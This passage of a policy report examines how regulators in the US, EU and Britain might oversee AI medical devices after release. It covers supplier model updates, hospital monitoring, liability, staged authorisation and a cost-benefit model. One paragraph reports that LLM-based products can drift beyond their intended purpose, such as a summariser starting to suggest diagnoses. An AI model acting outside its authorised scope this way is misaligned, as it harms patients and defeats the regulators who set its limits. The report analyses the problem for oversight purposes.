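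The computing power used to make a change is also a poor guide to its importance. Afdideh and colleagues discuss European guidelines that use one third of a general-purpose model's training computation as the threshold at which someone who modifies the model takes on a provider's duties. They cite the objection that some techniques can substantially alter a model's behaviour with very little computation.

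### What Britain learned from the AI Airlock

British device law does not yet formally provide for change control plans, although MHRA's *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report* supports their use. According to NHS guidance, they are intended for future UK device rules.

The MHRA has been studying how change plans might work in the AI Airlock, a programme in which it tries out regulatory approaches with manufacturers. The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and covered seven products chosen from 51 applications. NHS England's tool for summarising patients' hospital records at discharge was one of the products used to study change plans and surveillance.

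MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) recommends guidance on what a plan should contain, which changes it may cover and when a change to an AI device is significant. The agency also found that a statistically significant change in performance may not matter clinically. With enough X-rays, a manufacturer could detect a fall in specificity from 90% to 89.8%, but few radiologists would notice the extra false alarms. Thresholds for significant change therefore need to reflect what matters to patients as well as what the manufacturer can measure.

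The Airlock also found that products built on large language models can begin to do things outside their intended purpose if they lack active safeguards. A summarising tool might start suggesting diagnoses without an update from its manufacturer. The programme studied seven products, which is too few to show how common this is, and it studied some of them only in simulation workshops. Still, rules that apply only when a manufacturer changes its design could fail to cover this problem.

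### When a supplier changes the model

A manufacturer that runs its own copy of a foundation model can decide when to update it. If the product sends requests to a model on the supplier's servers, the supplier may be able to change the model without the manufacturer's agreement. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that these models can affect what a product refuses to answer and how it formats its output, and that the manufacturer may have little access to information about them.

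Suppose a hospital uses a regulated product that summarises patients' records. After the supplier of the underlying model updates it, the summaries become shorter and more of them leave out an allergy. The manufacturer has changed none of its own code but is still legally responsible for the product.

Quality rules may not catch changes in generative AI. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that US rules require manufacturers to verify a released product again when its design changes, but generative AI may change without any distinct modification. A change control plan could cover a move from one named version of the supplier's model to the next, but only if the supplier kept the old version available while the manufacturer tested the new one.

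In August 2026, the FDA used a discussion paper on generative AI to ask for public comments on how to handle software changes after authorisation. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the options range from recording changes in the manufacturer's quality system to requiring FDA authorisation before each one. The agency also asked how manufacturers should detect and evaluate a supplier's updates. Covington reports that possible methods include contracts and technical controls.

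A contract could require the supplier to announce updates in advance, and the manufacturer could run the same test cases every night to detect changes. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) recommends both, although Innolitics is a consultancy that sells help with this kind of work. Nightly tests are simple for a locked X-ray model, because a clearly different score on the same image shows that something has changed. A generative model can give different answers even when nobody has altered it, so the manufacturer has to compare error rates. To detect a rise from 1% to 2% in the share of summaries that omit an allergy, it would need to check about 800 summaries. Even then, it would discover the change only after the supplier had made it.

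The FDA also suggested that suppliers could voluntarily send it a confidential master file about their models. With the supplier's permission, manufacturers could refer to the file in their applications without seeing its confidential contents. A lawyer interviewed by MedTech Dive compares this to a gel capsule maker telling the FDA the capsule's ingredients without revealing them to the drug company that uses it. According to Innolitics, the file could include the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare and a commitment to give notice of updates. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that manufacturers would still have to show that their own devices were safe and effective.

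The FDA acknowledges that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information. A supplier with few medical customers might gain little from preparing a file, and promising to announce every update could slow its work for its other customers. Innolitics thinks suppliers might use disclosure to attract medical customers. That would work only if manufacturers had several suitable models to choose from and were willing to reject those without a file.

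A master file would also go out of date whenever the supplier changed the model. It could help the FDA review the first version of a device, but the manufacturer would then need notice of each update and enough time to test it. The proposal is at an early stage. The web page for FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as a basis for discussion and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers to act on it.

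## Who should watch a tool once it is in a hospital?

Several parties could watch a tool once it is in a hospital, but none of them has all the information and authority needed to find a fault and correct it. For example, a hospital that uses an AI tool to read X-rays may buy a new portable scanner without knowing that the manufacturer never trained the tool on images like the ones the scanner produces. The manufacturer knows what images it used but may not hear about the purchase. A radiologist may notice one or two unusual misses, but the regulator learns nothing until somebody files a report.

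### What each party can see and change

| | Can see | Can change | Lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Manufacturer** | Training data, code and complaints from all its customers | The model and its instructions | Patients' diagnoses, and news of changes at each hospital |
| **Hospital** | Its own equipment, staffing, scores and outcomes | Settings, workflow and whether to use the tool | Training data, other hospitals' results and often the staff to analyse its own |
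| **Clinician** | The image and the patient | The decision about that patient | Time, and the totals needed to calculate an error rate |
| **Regulator** | Test results and reports from many manufacturers | What manufacturers may sell and must do | Routine hospital data, and authority over how doctors practise |
| **Payer** | Bills from many hospitals | What it pays for, and on what conditions | Images, scores and software versions |
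| **Independent tester** | How rival products perform on the same images | Buyers' choices, if it publishes its results | Power to demand access or a correction |

Payers are insurers and public programmes such as Medicare. If one hospital misses a small collapsed lung and the patient goes to another a few days later, the payer may be the only organisation that knows about both visits. It could also refuse to pay for a tool unless the hospital monitored it. But payers want to limit spending as well as protect patients, and a bill wouldn't show whether the software contributed to the error.

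Independent testers could compare products before hospitals choose one. Health Innovation Network's *Aligning vision and reality* calls for national platforms in Britain that would test algorithms independently on benchmark datasets. Such a platform could run five X-ray tools on the same 3,000 images, a comparison that manufacturers have little reason to make. This testing would not show how radiologists on a busy night shift respond to the tools' flags.

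Hospitals are therefore usually best placed to notice local problems, and manufacturers to fix them. Making either solely responsible would work badly unless the other had to share information.

### Should regulators assess the whole system?

In *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software*, Gerke, Babic and colleagues (2020) argue that regulators should assess the system around a product as well as the product itself. That system includes the staff who enter the data, the doctors who respond to the output and the insurers who pay. They expect the gap between performance in tests and in ordinary practice to be bigger for this software than for a typical drug, because staffing, training and workflow affect how well the software works.

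One example is computer-aided detection for mammograms, which Medicare encouraged with financial incentives in the early 2000s. A later study found that doctors did no better with the software, and in some ways did worse.

The argument also applies to updates. Gerke and colleagues take an example from the FDA in which software warns doctors that a patient is about to become unstable. After the manufacturer retrains it, the software gives the warning 15 minutes earlier, with the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate. But if the patient still seems well when the alarm sounds, staff may begin to doubt the alarms and ignore them. A change control plan that tested only the software would let this update through.

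Insurers can undermine a safeguard too. A regulator might authorise a tool because doctors can always overrule it. But if an insurer pays only for what the tool recommends, doctors may rarely overrule it.

A full system approach could mean authorising a tool for one hospital at a time, possibly for use only by specific trained users. The regulator would examine that hospital's staffing and workflow, local insurers' payment rules and the law on liability, and would reassess the tool's use when any of them changed. Britain's fertility regulator does something loosely similar for mitochondrial replacement, a treatment that prevents a mother from passing on certain inherited diseases. It licenses each clinic and approves each patient's treatment.

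Gerke and colleagues conclude that today's device regulators could not do this, because they lack the expertise and resources, would face political obstacles and cannot easily control how people behave. The FDA has long held that it does not regulate the practice of medicine, and it might need new legal powers even to collect the information. It would also have far more decisions to make. If 5,000 American hospitals each used 20 AI devices, it would have to assess 100,000 combinations of hospital and device.

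Mammography in the United States suggests that a narrower version can work, since federal law already regulates the facilities that use the machines. But mammography is a single, fairly standard procedure, and hospitals use AI for hundreds of different tasks.

Gerke and colleagues propose smaller steps that regulators could take through the manufacturer. When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic eye disease, it required a training programme that taught users to take good images. Regulators could also ask for trials in the settings where hospitals plan to use a product, tests of how doctors and nurses react to it, and reviews of usage statistics. A product regulator can require all this of a company, but it may be unable to make a hospital send its staff to the training.

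### How the EU AI Act divides the work

The EU's AI Act puts duties directly on hospitals, which it classes as deployers. The manufacturer of an AI device is usually the provider. AI devices that need a notified body's assessment count as high-risk, and their providers must manage risks, control the quality of training data, test accuracy and monitor the product after sale.

Under Article 26, a hospital that uses a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system operates and assign competent people to oversee it. If the hospital has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must tell the provider and stop using the system. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If the system missed a collapsed lung, these logs could supply the score and software version that the manufacturer needs to investigate. But the hospital bases its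 monitoring on the provider's instructions, so vague instructions would leave it with little to do.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to start on August 2, 2027, but standards and guidance were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 2026, postponed them to August 2, 2028. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that the Commission had proposed a start date that depended on certain conditions, but lawmakers chose a fixed one.

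A product already on sale by then can stay on sale without meeting the new obligations unless its design changes significantly. Hospitals could therefore be using exempt X-ray tools well after 2028, and manufacturers have another reason to leave old software unchanged.

Lawmakers also disagreed about whether these rules should cover devices. In March 2026, the European Parliament backed an amendment that would have moved device law to Section B of the Act's first annex, according to IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* (2026). Most of the Act does not apply directly to products in Section B, so their AI requirements have to come from their own sector's law.

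The trade group MedTech Europe supported the move. Its *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. The software's maker must already prove clinical validity and carry out postmarket surveillance under device law, so a separate process for the AI would repeat the work without making patients safer. The campaign group Health Action International objected in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose any meaningful obligations. The final deal in May kept medical devices under the high-risk rules, though MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) notes that industrial AI received an exemption.

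The Commission must now specify, by August 2, 2027, where it will relax the AI Act's requirements because device law already gives equal protection. This power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, but not the hospital's duties in Article 26. That seems right, because the complaint about duplication is about manufacturers, and EU device law places few duties on hospitals for Article 26 to duplicate. Moving medical devices to Section B would still have removed Article 26 for them.

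Such a move is still possible, because the European Commission's separate proposal to reform device law (2025) would also amend the list of laws in that annex. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's text. The full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing bodies, warns that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Some of its members earn money from those checks, and MedTech Europe's members would save money without them.

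### Do hospitals have the capacity?

Many American hospitals use predictive software without testing it on their own patients. In a 2025 Health Affairs paper, Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey in which 65% of hospitals reported using predictive models, including AI. Of those hospitals, 61% had evaluated models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had evaluated them for bias. Hospitals were more likely to do these checks if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or developed their own models.

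The survey covered billing and scheduling models as well as clinical ones, and hospitals reported on their own work. A hospital that checked one model once could count as having evaluated its models, so the figures may overstate how much testing hospitals do. They also predate much of the recent growth in medical AI.

The Academic Pediatric Association's *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) describes recommendations that hospitals get validation and bias data from vendors, test tools on local data and monitor most closely the tools that most directly affect patients. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has published guidance with the Coalition for Health AI. The Commission plans a voluntary certification for its more than 22,000 accredited and certified organisations, according to HealthExec's *Healthcare AI today*. This will probably attract mainly the hospitals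 that already have the staff to earn it. The law firm Hooper Lundy says practice remains inconsistent, partly because federal and state law do not require such governance.

Small hospitals see too few cases to detect a moderate loss of sensitivity, even if they hire more data scientists. A rural hospital that sees ten collapsed lungs a year would need almost seven years to collect the 69 cases it takes to detect a fall from 90% to 80%. Someone therefore needs to combine its cases with those of other hospitals. The hospital can still discover on its own that the flags don't appear on the radiologist's screen, or that the tool raises far too many false alarms.

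### What patients, hospitals and companies told the FDA

In September 2025, the FDA asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It received more than 100 comments, and MedTech Dive describes a clear split between patients, medical groups and companies.

Patients wanted stronger reporting that also covers harms the usual measures leave out. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, wrote that when a device goes wrong, patients may face extra appointments and tests, or confusion about why their care has changed. A manufacturer that counted only missed collapsed lungs would overlook a patient who came back for an unnecessary second X-ray. Dan Noyes, a healthcare AI strategist with a chronic illness, asked that patients be told how AI contributes to their care and when a model has been updated.

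Medical groups agreed that someone should monitor these devices but wanted manufacturers to do it. The American Hospital Association argued that hospitals struggle to find flaws in software whose workings they cannot see, and that some rural hospitals may lack the staff to monitor it. The American College of Surgeons also wanted vendors, not surgeons, to have this duty. According to the trade publication 24x7, the hospital association asked that the riskiest devices be monitored most closely and that the new requirements not apply to decision-support software outside device law. It also suggested that a manufacturer with a detailed monitoring plan could get through 510(k) review more easily.

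Companies opposed new universal requirements. AdvaMed, a trade group, said existing quality rules provide "robust mechanisms" for surveillance and that duplicating them could harm patients and innovation. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association argued that locked models may not need postmarket monitoring, unlike models that update themselves.

The argument about locked models is the least convincing of these, because the performance of locked software can still drift. AdvaMed is right that manufacturers already have to investigate complaints, but a gradual fall in sensitivity may never lead to a complaint.

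The hospitals' argument is stronger because only the manufacturer can retrain the model. But the manufacturer needs the hospitals' diagnoses to measure the model's sensitivity. Requiring manufacturers to monitor the model would therefore mean requiring hospitals to supply data, even if someone else did the analysis.

### Britain's shared-responsibility model

Britain's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare asked similar questions in a call for evidence that ran from December 2025 to February 2026 and received 761 responses. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that 73% disagreed that the current framework was sufficient to ensure safety and performance, and 65% wanted more postmarket surveillance.

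Respondents disagreed more about how strict the rules should be. A UK government report on the evidence gives these results:

| Respondents | Rules too loose or somewhat loose | Rules too restrictive or somewhat restrictive |
|---|---|---|
| **Patients and public** | 77% | Not given |
| **Healthcare professionals** | 52% | 37% |
| **Healthcare providers** | 38% | 48% |
| **Industry** | Not given | 65% |

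Clinicians were more likely than their employers to want tighter rules. People chose whether to respond, so the percentages may not represent each group as a whole.

On September 10, 2026, the commission recommended staged authorisation and a model in which manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators each have distinct responsibilities. HTN reports that contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers should state which risk controls each side will carry out, so that frontline staff are not left with all the work after deployment.

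A contract for the X-ray tool could require the hospital to give a month's notice before it starts using a new scanner, and require the manufacturer to test the tool on that scanner's images and send the hospital the results. This would address the scanner problem if both sides kept to it. But a small hospital may have to accept whatever terms a large vendor offers. Standard terms for the whole NHS would help with that, though patients would still have no say in the contract.

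The commission also wants health departments to develop an AI readiness toolkit. A hospital could use it to judge whether it is prepared for a particular product, and would share its own methods in return for access to other hospitals' experience. This should spare hospitals from each working out the same procedures, but they would still need staff to carry them out. In MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, the commission's research partner, says the "real test" is whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI on the scale needed.

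The commission recommends that the Department of Health and Social Care bring health organisations together to ensure patients get redress when care falls below a reasonable standard. It also recommends fines for manufacturers that break the law and a searchable public source of safety information about individual AI devices. None of this has legal force yet, and a cross-government response is still to come.

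### Who is liable when a patient is harmed?

Respondents to the British call for evidence disagreed about liability. Some emphasised the hospital's responsibility to deploy a tool safely, while others emphasised the clinician's responsibility for the final decision. A third group said the manufacturer must make sure its product keeps working safely wherever it is used.

Who is at fault for an error may depend on details that only monitoring would record. Suppose the X-ray tool misses a collapsed lung on an image from a new scanner. If the instructions ruled out using the tool with that scanner, the hospital looks most at fault. If the instructions didn't mention scanners, the manufacturer looks most at fault. If the radiologist opened the image promptly and overlooked an obvious collapsed lung, the tool's error may have made no difference.

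American law leaves most makers of AI devices open to lawsuits. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the Supreme Court held that premarket approval blocks many claims under state law. Nearly all AI devices instead go through 510(k) clearance, which generally does not block those claims. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. It can make a manufacturer liable for a defect that appears after sale if the manufacturer still controls the software through updates.

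Hospitals can also take on more liability by changing a tool. *AI Governance in Health Care*, a guide from the law firm Baker Donelson, describes emerging frameworks under which an organisation that substantially modifies an AI system, or intentionally misuses it, may count as a developer. If it and the original developer both contributed to harming a patient, they would be jointly and severally liable, meaning the patient could recover the full amount from either. If the original developer was a start-up that had gone bankrupt, the hospital might have to pay everything.

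Cautious hospitals might avoid useful work, such as retraining a model on their own records, if it could legally make them developers. All four health systems in the largest evaluation of Epic's second sepsis model had retrained it this way. The rules should therefore distinguish between adjusting a product as the manufacturer intended and altering it in ways the manufacturer never tested.

Liability can also discourage a hospital from looking for problems. If a hospital measures the tool's sensitivity, finds it has fallen and keeps using the tool, the measurement becomes evidence against it. A hospital that never checked can say it didn't know. A legal duty to monitor would weaken that excuse. Confidential reporting to an independent body, which the Academic Pediatric Association's guidance recommends, would make admitting a problem less risky.

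### Would continuous duties favour large vendors and rich hospitals?

Much of the cost of monitoring is the same whether a company has ten customers or a thousand. If a monitoring system costs $500,000 a year to run, a manufacturer that supplies 500 hospitals spends $1,000 per hospital, while one that supplies ten spends $50,000. The smaller company may have to raise its prices, sell itself to a larger one or leave the market.

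Companies that make electronic medical records have a further advantage, because their systems already hold the tool's scores and the patients' later diagnoses. In the survey that Nong and colleagues analysed, 79% of the hospitals with predictive models used models from their records vendor. A start-up has to negotiate with each hospital for the same data, sometimes while competing against the hospital's records vendor for the sale.

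The American Hospital Association warns that small, rural and safety-net hospitals (those that treat many poor or uninsured patients) may lack the resources to manage complex AI, which could widen the digital divide between hospitals. If the law required every hospital to monitor its own tools, some would probably stop using them, and their patients would lose any benefit the tools provided.

One reply is to match the duties to the risk, as both the hospital association and the device companies want. This would help a company with a low-risk product, but not one whose tool detects collapsed lungs. Another is to require less of small firms. The EU's 2026 amendment extends some of the AI Act's relief for small businesses to somewhat larger ones. Relief from paperwork seems reasonable, but relief from monitoring would be hard to justify, since a missed diagnosis is just as harmful when a small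 company made the software. Exempting small hospitals would leave their patients with the least protection.

A national testing platform or a common monitoring service could deal with the cost more directly by spreading fixed costs over many manufacturers and hospitals. Pooling would give small hospitals the case numbers they lack. Start-ups would also need access to diagnoses held in other companies' record systems, on terms that prevent those companies from keeping rivals out.

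Monitoring could even help some small companies, because a start-up could show cautious buyers good results from 20 hospitals. The net effect is uncertain, because the United States, the EU and Britain do not yet require every manufacturer to measure accuracy continuously.

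## Can less evidence before release be traded for more monitoring after it?

In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about some AI devices in return for closer monitoring after release. The question was part of its discussion paper on generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content. Under such a trade, a company could start selling its product with less evidence but would have to give the regulator more later.

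The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and the FDA leaves open whether current law would allow the ideas in it. In *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), the agency had already committed to exploring options that might need new powers. Lenz thinks the premarket ideas fit within existing processes but the postmarket controls may not. The FDA could therefore find it easier to relax its demands before release than to enforce stricter ones afterwards. Any formal policy may also be years away. Covington points out that the agency published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and that the key guidance took years to follow.

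### What the FDA is considering

The X-ray tool takes one kind of image and returns one kind of score, so a few thousand well-chosen X-rays can represent most of the images it will process. A chatbot that advises patients, however, accepts any question in any wording. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, quotes the FDA's view that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for the usual testing to be practical.

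The FDA would first place each function of a product on a grid with two axes. One axis is how independently the software acts. It runs from giving information, through directing the user to do something, to taking action under a clinician's supervision and finally taking action alone. The other axis is how serious the consequences are if someone relies on a wrong output. Innolitics reports these examples from the paper:

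| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Directs the user** | Suggesting hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Telling someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department |
| **Acts alone** | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting orders for clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke |

A company could not move its product down the grid by adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction. A chatbot can move up the grid during a conversation if it begins with general information and ends by recommending a dose. The FDA would count sending either too many or too few people to the emergency department as a harm. Arnold & Porter adds that the agency is considering whether functions for patients carry more risk than functions for clinicians, because patients may be less able to judge an answer.

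Covington notes that the grid does not yet show what evidence each position would require or how the positions correspond to Classes I, II and III. A company therefore can't tell how much premarket work it would avoid by accepting more monitoring after release.

For premarket evaluation, the FDA is considering a competency-based approach inspired by how doctors qualify. Medical students pass exams and then work under supervision, rather than meeting every possible patient before they graduate. The equivalent of the exams would be benchmarking, which means running the finished product through large sets of standard test cases. The paper lists ten elements to choose from. Three concern safety, such as recognising an emergency and staying within the product's intended scope. Four concern clinical skill, including asking the right follow-up questions and calculating doses correctly. Two concern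 consistency across different wordings and different groups of patients. The last is for agentic systems, which plan and carry out several steps by themselves.

A high benchmark score can be misleading if the test questions were in the model's training data, because the model may have memorised the answers. The FDA acknowledges this problem with public benchmarks. It also expects graders to be independent of the manufacturer and the model's developer, even if the grader is another language model.

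Clinical confirmation would follow benchmarking, and the FDA describes five methods for it. From least to most rigorous, they are testing the device on past patients' data, running it silently in a live clinic, having actors play patients, asking clinicians to judge its handling of real cases, and conducting a prospective study. Not every device would need a prospective study. If a question has no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a clinician panel or with a median clinician. The same device could meet one standard and fail the other, since a panel will often catch things that a typical doctor misses.

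After release, the manufacturer could repeat the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of real cases, or watch for declining performance. The agency also asks whether other software could do some of the supervision. Repeating a benchmark can show that the software has changed, but not that patients are asking about things the benchmark leaves out. Clinicians reviewing real conversations could notice that, but they won't know whether a patient was in intensive care the next day unless somebody links the conversation to later medical records.

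### Who wants the trade?

RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments, with competing views on how to regulate these devices. The comments came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Many addressed other parts of the paper, so the total doesn't show how much support there is for trading evidence before release for monitoring after it.

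The consultancy Innolitics is in favour and said it would file a comment. It argues that a premarket study measures one version of a product on one group of patients, and can bankrupt a company before it has any revenue. Monitoring continues for as long as people use the product and can catch failures that nobody could have predicted. Innolitics also says any serious manufacturer will monitor its product anyway.

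That last point weakens the argument. If good companies would monitor their products anyway, a promise to do so gives the regulator little in return for accepting a weaker study. Monitoring finds failures that studies miss, but it may not find the failures that studies would have caught, or find them before many patients are hurt.

Hospitals and doctors care more about who would do the work. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance because the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. This fits the trade if the companies do the extra monitoring. The American Hospital Association had already suggested something similar for 510(k) review.

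Business groups are wary of fixed requirements. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two-axis grid as a way to decide how much evidence a product needs, but not as a new classification system. The Chamber wants objective criteria with worked examples, because two companies could now place similar products differently. It also fears that sharp boundaries would lead companies to design products around the categories rather than the actual risk. It prefers tests of specific tasks to broad claims of "competency", and it wants the FDA to explain when silent running in a clinic provides enough evidence. It also asks for monitoring controls suited to each product's intended use.

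Matching the rules to the risk is sensible, but trading premarket evidence for monitoring requires a firm commitment to the monitoring. If the FDA required less evidence before release and let each company decide how much monitoring was proportionate, it could get less evidence at both stages. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that the agency may end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates".

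Lenz notes that FDA guidance already lets postmarket data fill gaps in the evidence that a new device is effective, but says that in her firm's experience the agency's device centre has been reluctant to accept this.

### Letting a product in by stages

A regulator can also authorise a product in stages, relaxing limits on its use as evidence accumulates. HTN reported that Britain's commission on healthcare AI recommended this approach, called staged authorisation. A chatbot that adjusts insulin doses might start in five clinics with a nurse approving every change, then move to 50 clinics with a nurse checking one change in ten. The fines the commission proposed, which have no legal force yet, could also apply to manufacturers that fail to collect the required evidence.

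Utah already has a small scheme of this kind. In October 2026, it began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients and reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

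For the first 100 patients, the pilot protects people about as well as a premarket study would, because a mistake has to get past a physician before it reaches anyone. However, by the rule of three, the true rate of dangerous prescriptions could still be as high as 3% if physicians find none among those 100 patients, or 0.6% if they find none among 500. The weekly sample would detect a later problem slowly. If physicians checked 20 prescriptions a week and 1% of all prescriptions were unsafe, they would have only an 18% chance of seeing an unsafe one in any given week.

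These limits are tolerable for acne creams, which rarely do lasting damage, but would not be for insulin. A scheme for riskier drugs would need larger stages and should set a maximum error rate for moving to the next one, so that a product can't advance just by reaching a certain number of patients.

### How earlier trades have worked out

Germany has run a similar scheme for digital health since 2020. Doctors can prescribe certain health apps, and public insurers must pay for them. An app needs a CE mark and must meet safety and data protection requirements before it enters the national directory. If the manufacturer can't yet prove that the app benefits patients, the app can enter provisionally for 12 months, extendable to 24, while the manufacturer runs a study. Germany therefore postpones proof of benefit but not the basic safety checks. It originally limited the scheme to Class I and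 IIa devices.

By the end of 2024, 68 apps had entered the directory, according to Germany's national association of public health insurers. Only 12 had proved a benefit when they entered. Of the other 56, roughly half had since gained a permanent listing and about ten had left the directory. The rest were still provisional. Some manufacturers left because they ran out of money, so leaving doesn't show that an app was useless. Most of the apps that completed the trial period passed.

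Insurers had spent about €234 million on the apps by then. Manufacturers could largely set their own prices for the first year, and charged about €540 on average, compared with about €225 after negotiation. Insurers were paying the most for apps while the evidence was weakest. A scheme could instead pay a low price during the provisional period and a higher one after proof of benefit.

American drug regulation has a longer record with this trade. Since 1992, the FDA has given accelerated approval to some drugs for serious diseases on the basis of an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour. The company then has to run a confirmatory trial. The policy began during the AIDS epidemic, when many patients would have died before full trials finished.

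*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown that 20 of them (43%) lengthened survival or improved quality of life. The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, at least nine of them without that evidence. Companies had withdrawn ten, and seven were still unresolved after a median of 6.3 years.

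Many confirmatory trials run late. In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department found that 104 drug applications with accelerated approval had unfinished confirmatory trials, and 35 of these were past their original completion date. Medicare and Medicaid had spent more than $18 billion in four years on drugs with overdue trials.

Withdrawing a product can take years even after a trial shows that it doesn't work. The FDA gave accelerated approval in 2011 to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. In 2019, a confirmatory trial showed that it didn't work. The agency proposed withdrawal in 2020, but the company contested it, and the drug stayed on sale until April 2023. Congress changed the law in late 2022 so that the FDA can require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval and can withdraw a drug faster. Those powers apply to drugs, so the FDA would need similar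 powers over devices for the trade to work there.

The FDA is trying a version of this trade for digital health devices in a pilot called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), announced in December 2025. It planned to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four areas covering heart, kidney and metabolic disease, muscle and joint problems, and mental health. The agency may decline to enforce certain requirements, including premarket authorisation, while participants collect and report real-world data. The pilot works alongside a Medicare payment experiment that rewards care providers for improving patients' health, so there is some money for measuring results. An app's effect on blood pressure could be visible within months, but its effect on heart attacks would take years to measure.

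Germany and TEMPO have a useful safeguard that accelerated approval lacks, because a company that misses its deadline can lose access to the market. A provisional listing in Germany expires unless the manufacturer provides the required evidence, and a device in TEMPO still needs ordinary authorisation if the FDA stops making an exception for it. Under accelerated approval, the drug stays on sale until the company withdraws it or the FDA succeeds in forcing its withdrawal, so a company with a weak drug gains from every delay.

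### A simple model of the trade

Suppose a new tool is either harmful or good, and nobody knows which. The regulator can require a study that delays release by *D* days, or release the tool now and withdraw it *T* days later if it proves harmful. If *p* is the chance that the tool is harmful, *h* the harms per use if it is, *b* the benefits per use if it is good, and *U* the uses per day, early release does better on average if:

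p × h × U × T < (1 − p) × b × U × D

The left side is the expected harm before withdrawal, and the right side is the expected benefit that patients would lose by waiting.

Suppose a tool is used 50,000 times a day and is equally likely to be harmful or good. If it is harmful, it causes one harm per 1,000 uses and hurts 50 people a day. If it is good, it produces 0.5 benefits per 1,000 uses and helps 25 people a day, so delaying release for a one-year study would deprive 9,125 people of that benefit. A harmful tool would hurt the same number in 182.5 days, so early release is better only if the regulator can get a harmful tool out of use within that time.

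The number of uses appears on both sides of the formula and cancels out, which gives:

T < D × (b ÷ h) × (1 − p) ÷ p

A more popular tool raises the stakes without changing the deadline. The deadline changes a lot with the other inputs:

| Change to the example | Days before early release becomes worse |
|---|---|
| No change | 183 |
| The chance that the tool is harmful is 20% | 730 |
| The chance that the tool is harmful is 80% | 46 |
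| A harmful tool causes 5 harms per 1,000 uses | 37 |
| The study takes 30 days | 15 |
| The study would catch only half of harmful tools | 365 |

In the last case, half of the harmful tools would reach patients even if the study were done, so skipping it does less damage. This supports trading away weak studies, though the regulator could also ask for better ones.

The X-ray tool is a poor candidate for this trade. Suppose testing it on stored images would delay release by 30 days. Skipping the test would be worthwhile only if a harmful version were out of use within 15 days, but a busy hospital needs about 69 days of confirmed cases just to detect a large fall in sensitivity. Replacing a long trial with monitoring makes more sense than replacing a quick test.

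The model assumes, among other things, that the tool reaches full use on its first day. Suppose instead that use grows steadily from zero to 50,000 a day over a year, and that the study postpones this growth by a year without changing when the product retires. A harmful tool then has few users in its early months, but patients who wait for a good one still lose a full year of use at the final level, so the deadline doubles to 365 days. However, fewer early uses also give the monitors fewer cases to learn from, so they take longer to notice a harmful tool.

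The model also assumes that one harm cancels out one benefit. If the harm is a missed stroke and the benefit is a shorter wait for a prescription, the regulator should give one harm the same weight as many benefits. Giving it the weight of ten would cut the deadline from 183 days to 18. The model further assumes that monitoring never removes a good tool by mistake. False alarms would reduce the benefit of early release.

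The assumption most likely to be wrong is that requiring less evidence before release would not change the chance that a tool is harmful. Companies currently have a reason to drop products that do badly in testing. If they could sell first and test later, more bad products would reach the market. If that chance rose from one half to two thirds, the deadline would fall to 91 days.

### When would the trade be safe enough?

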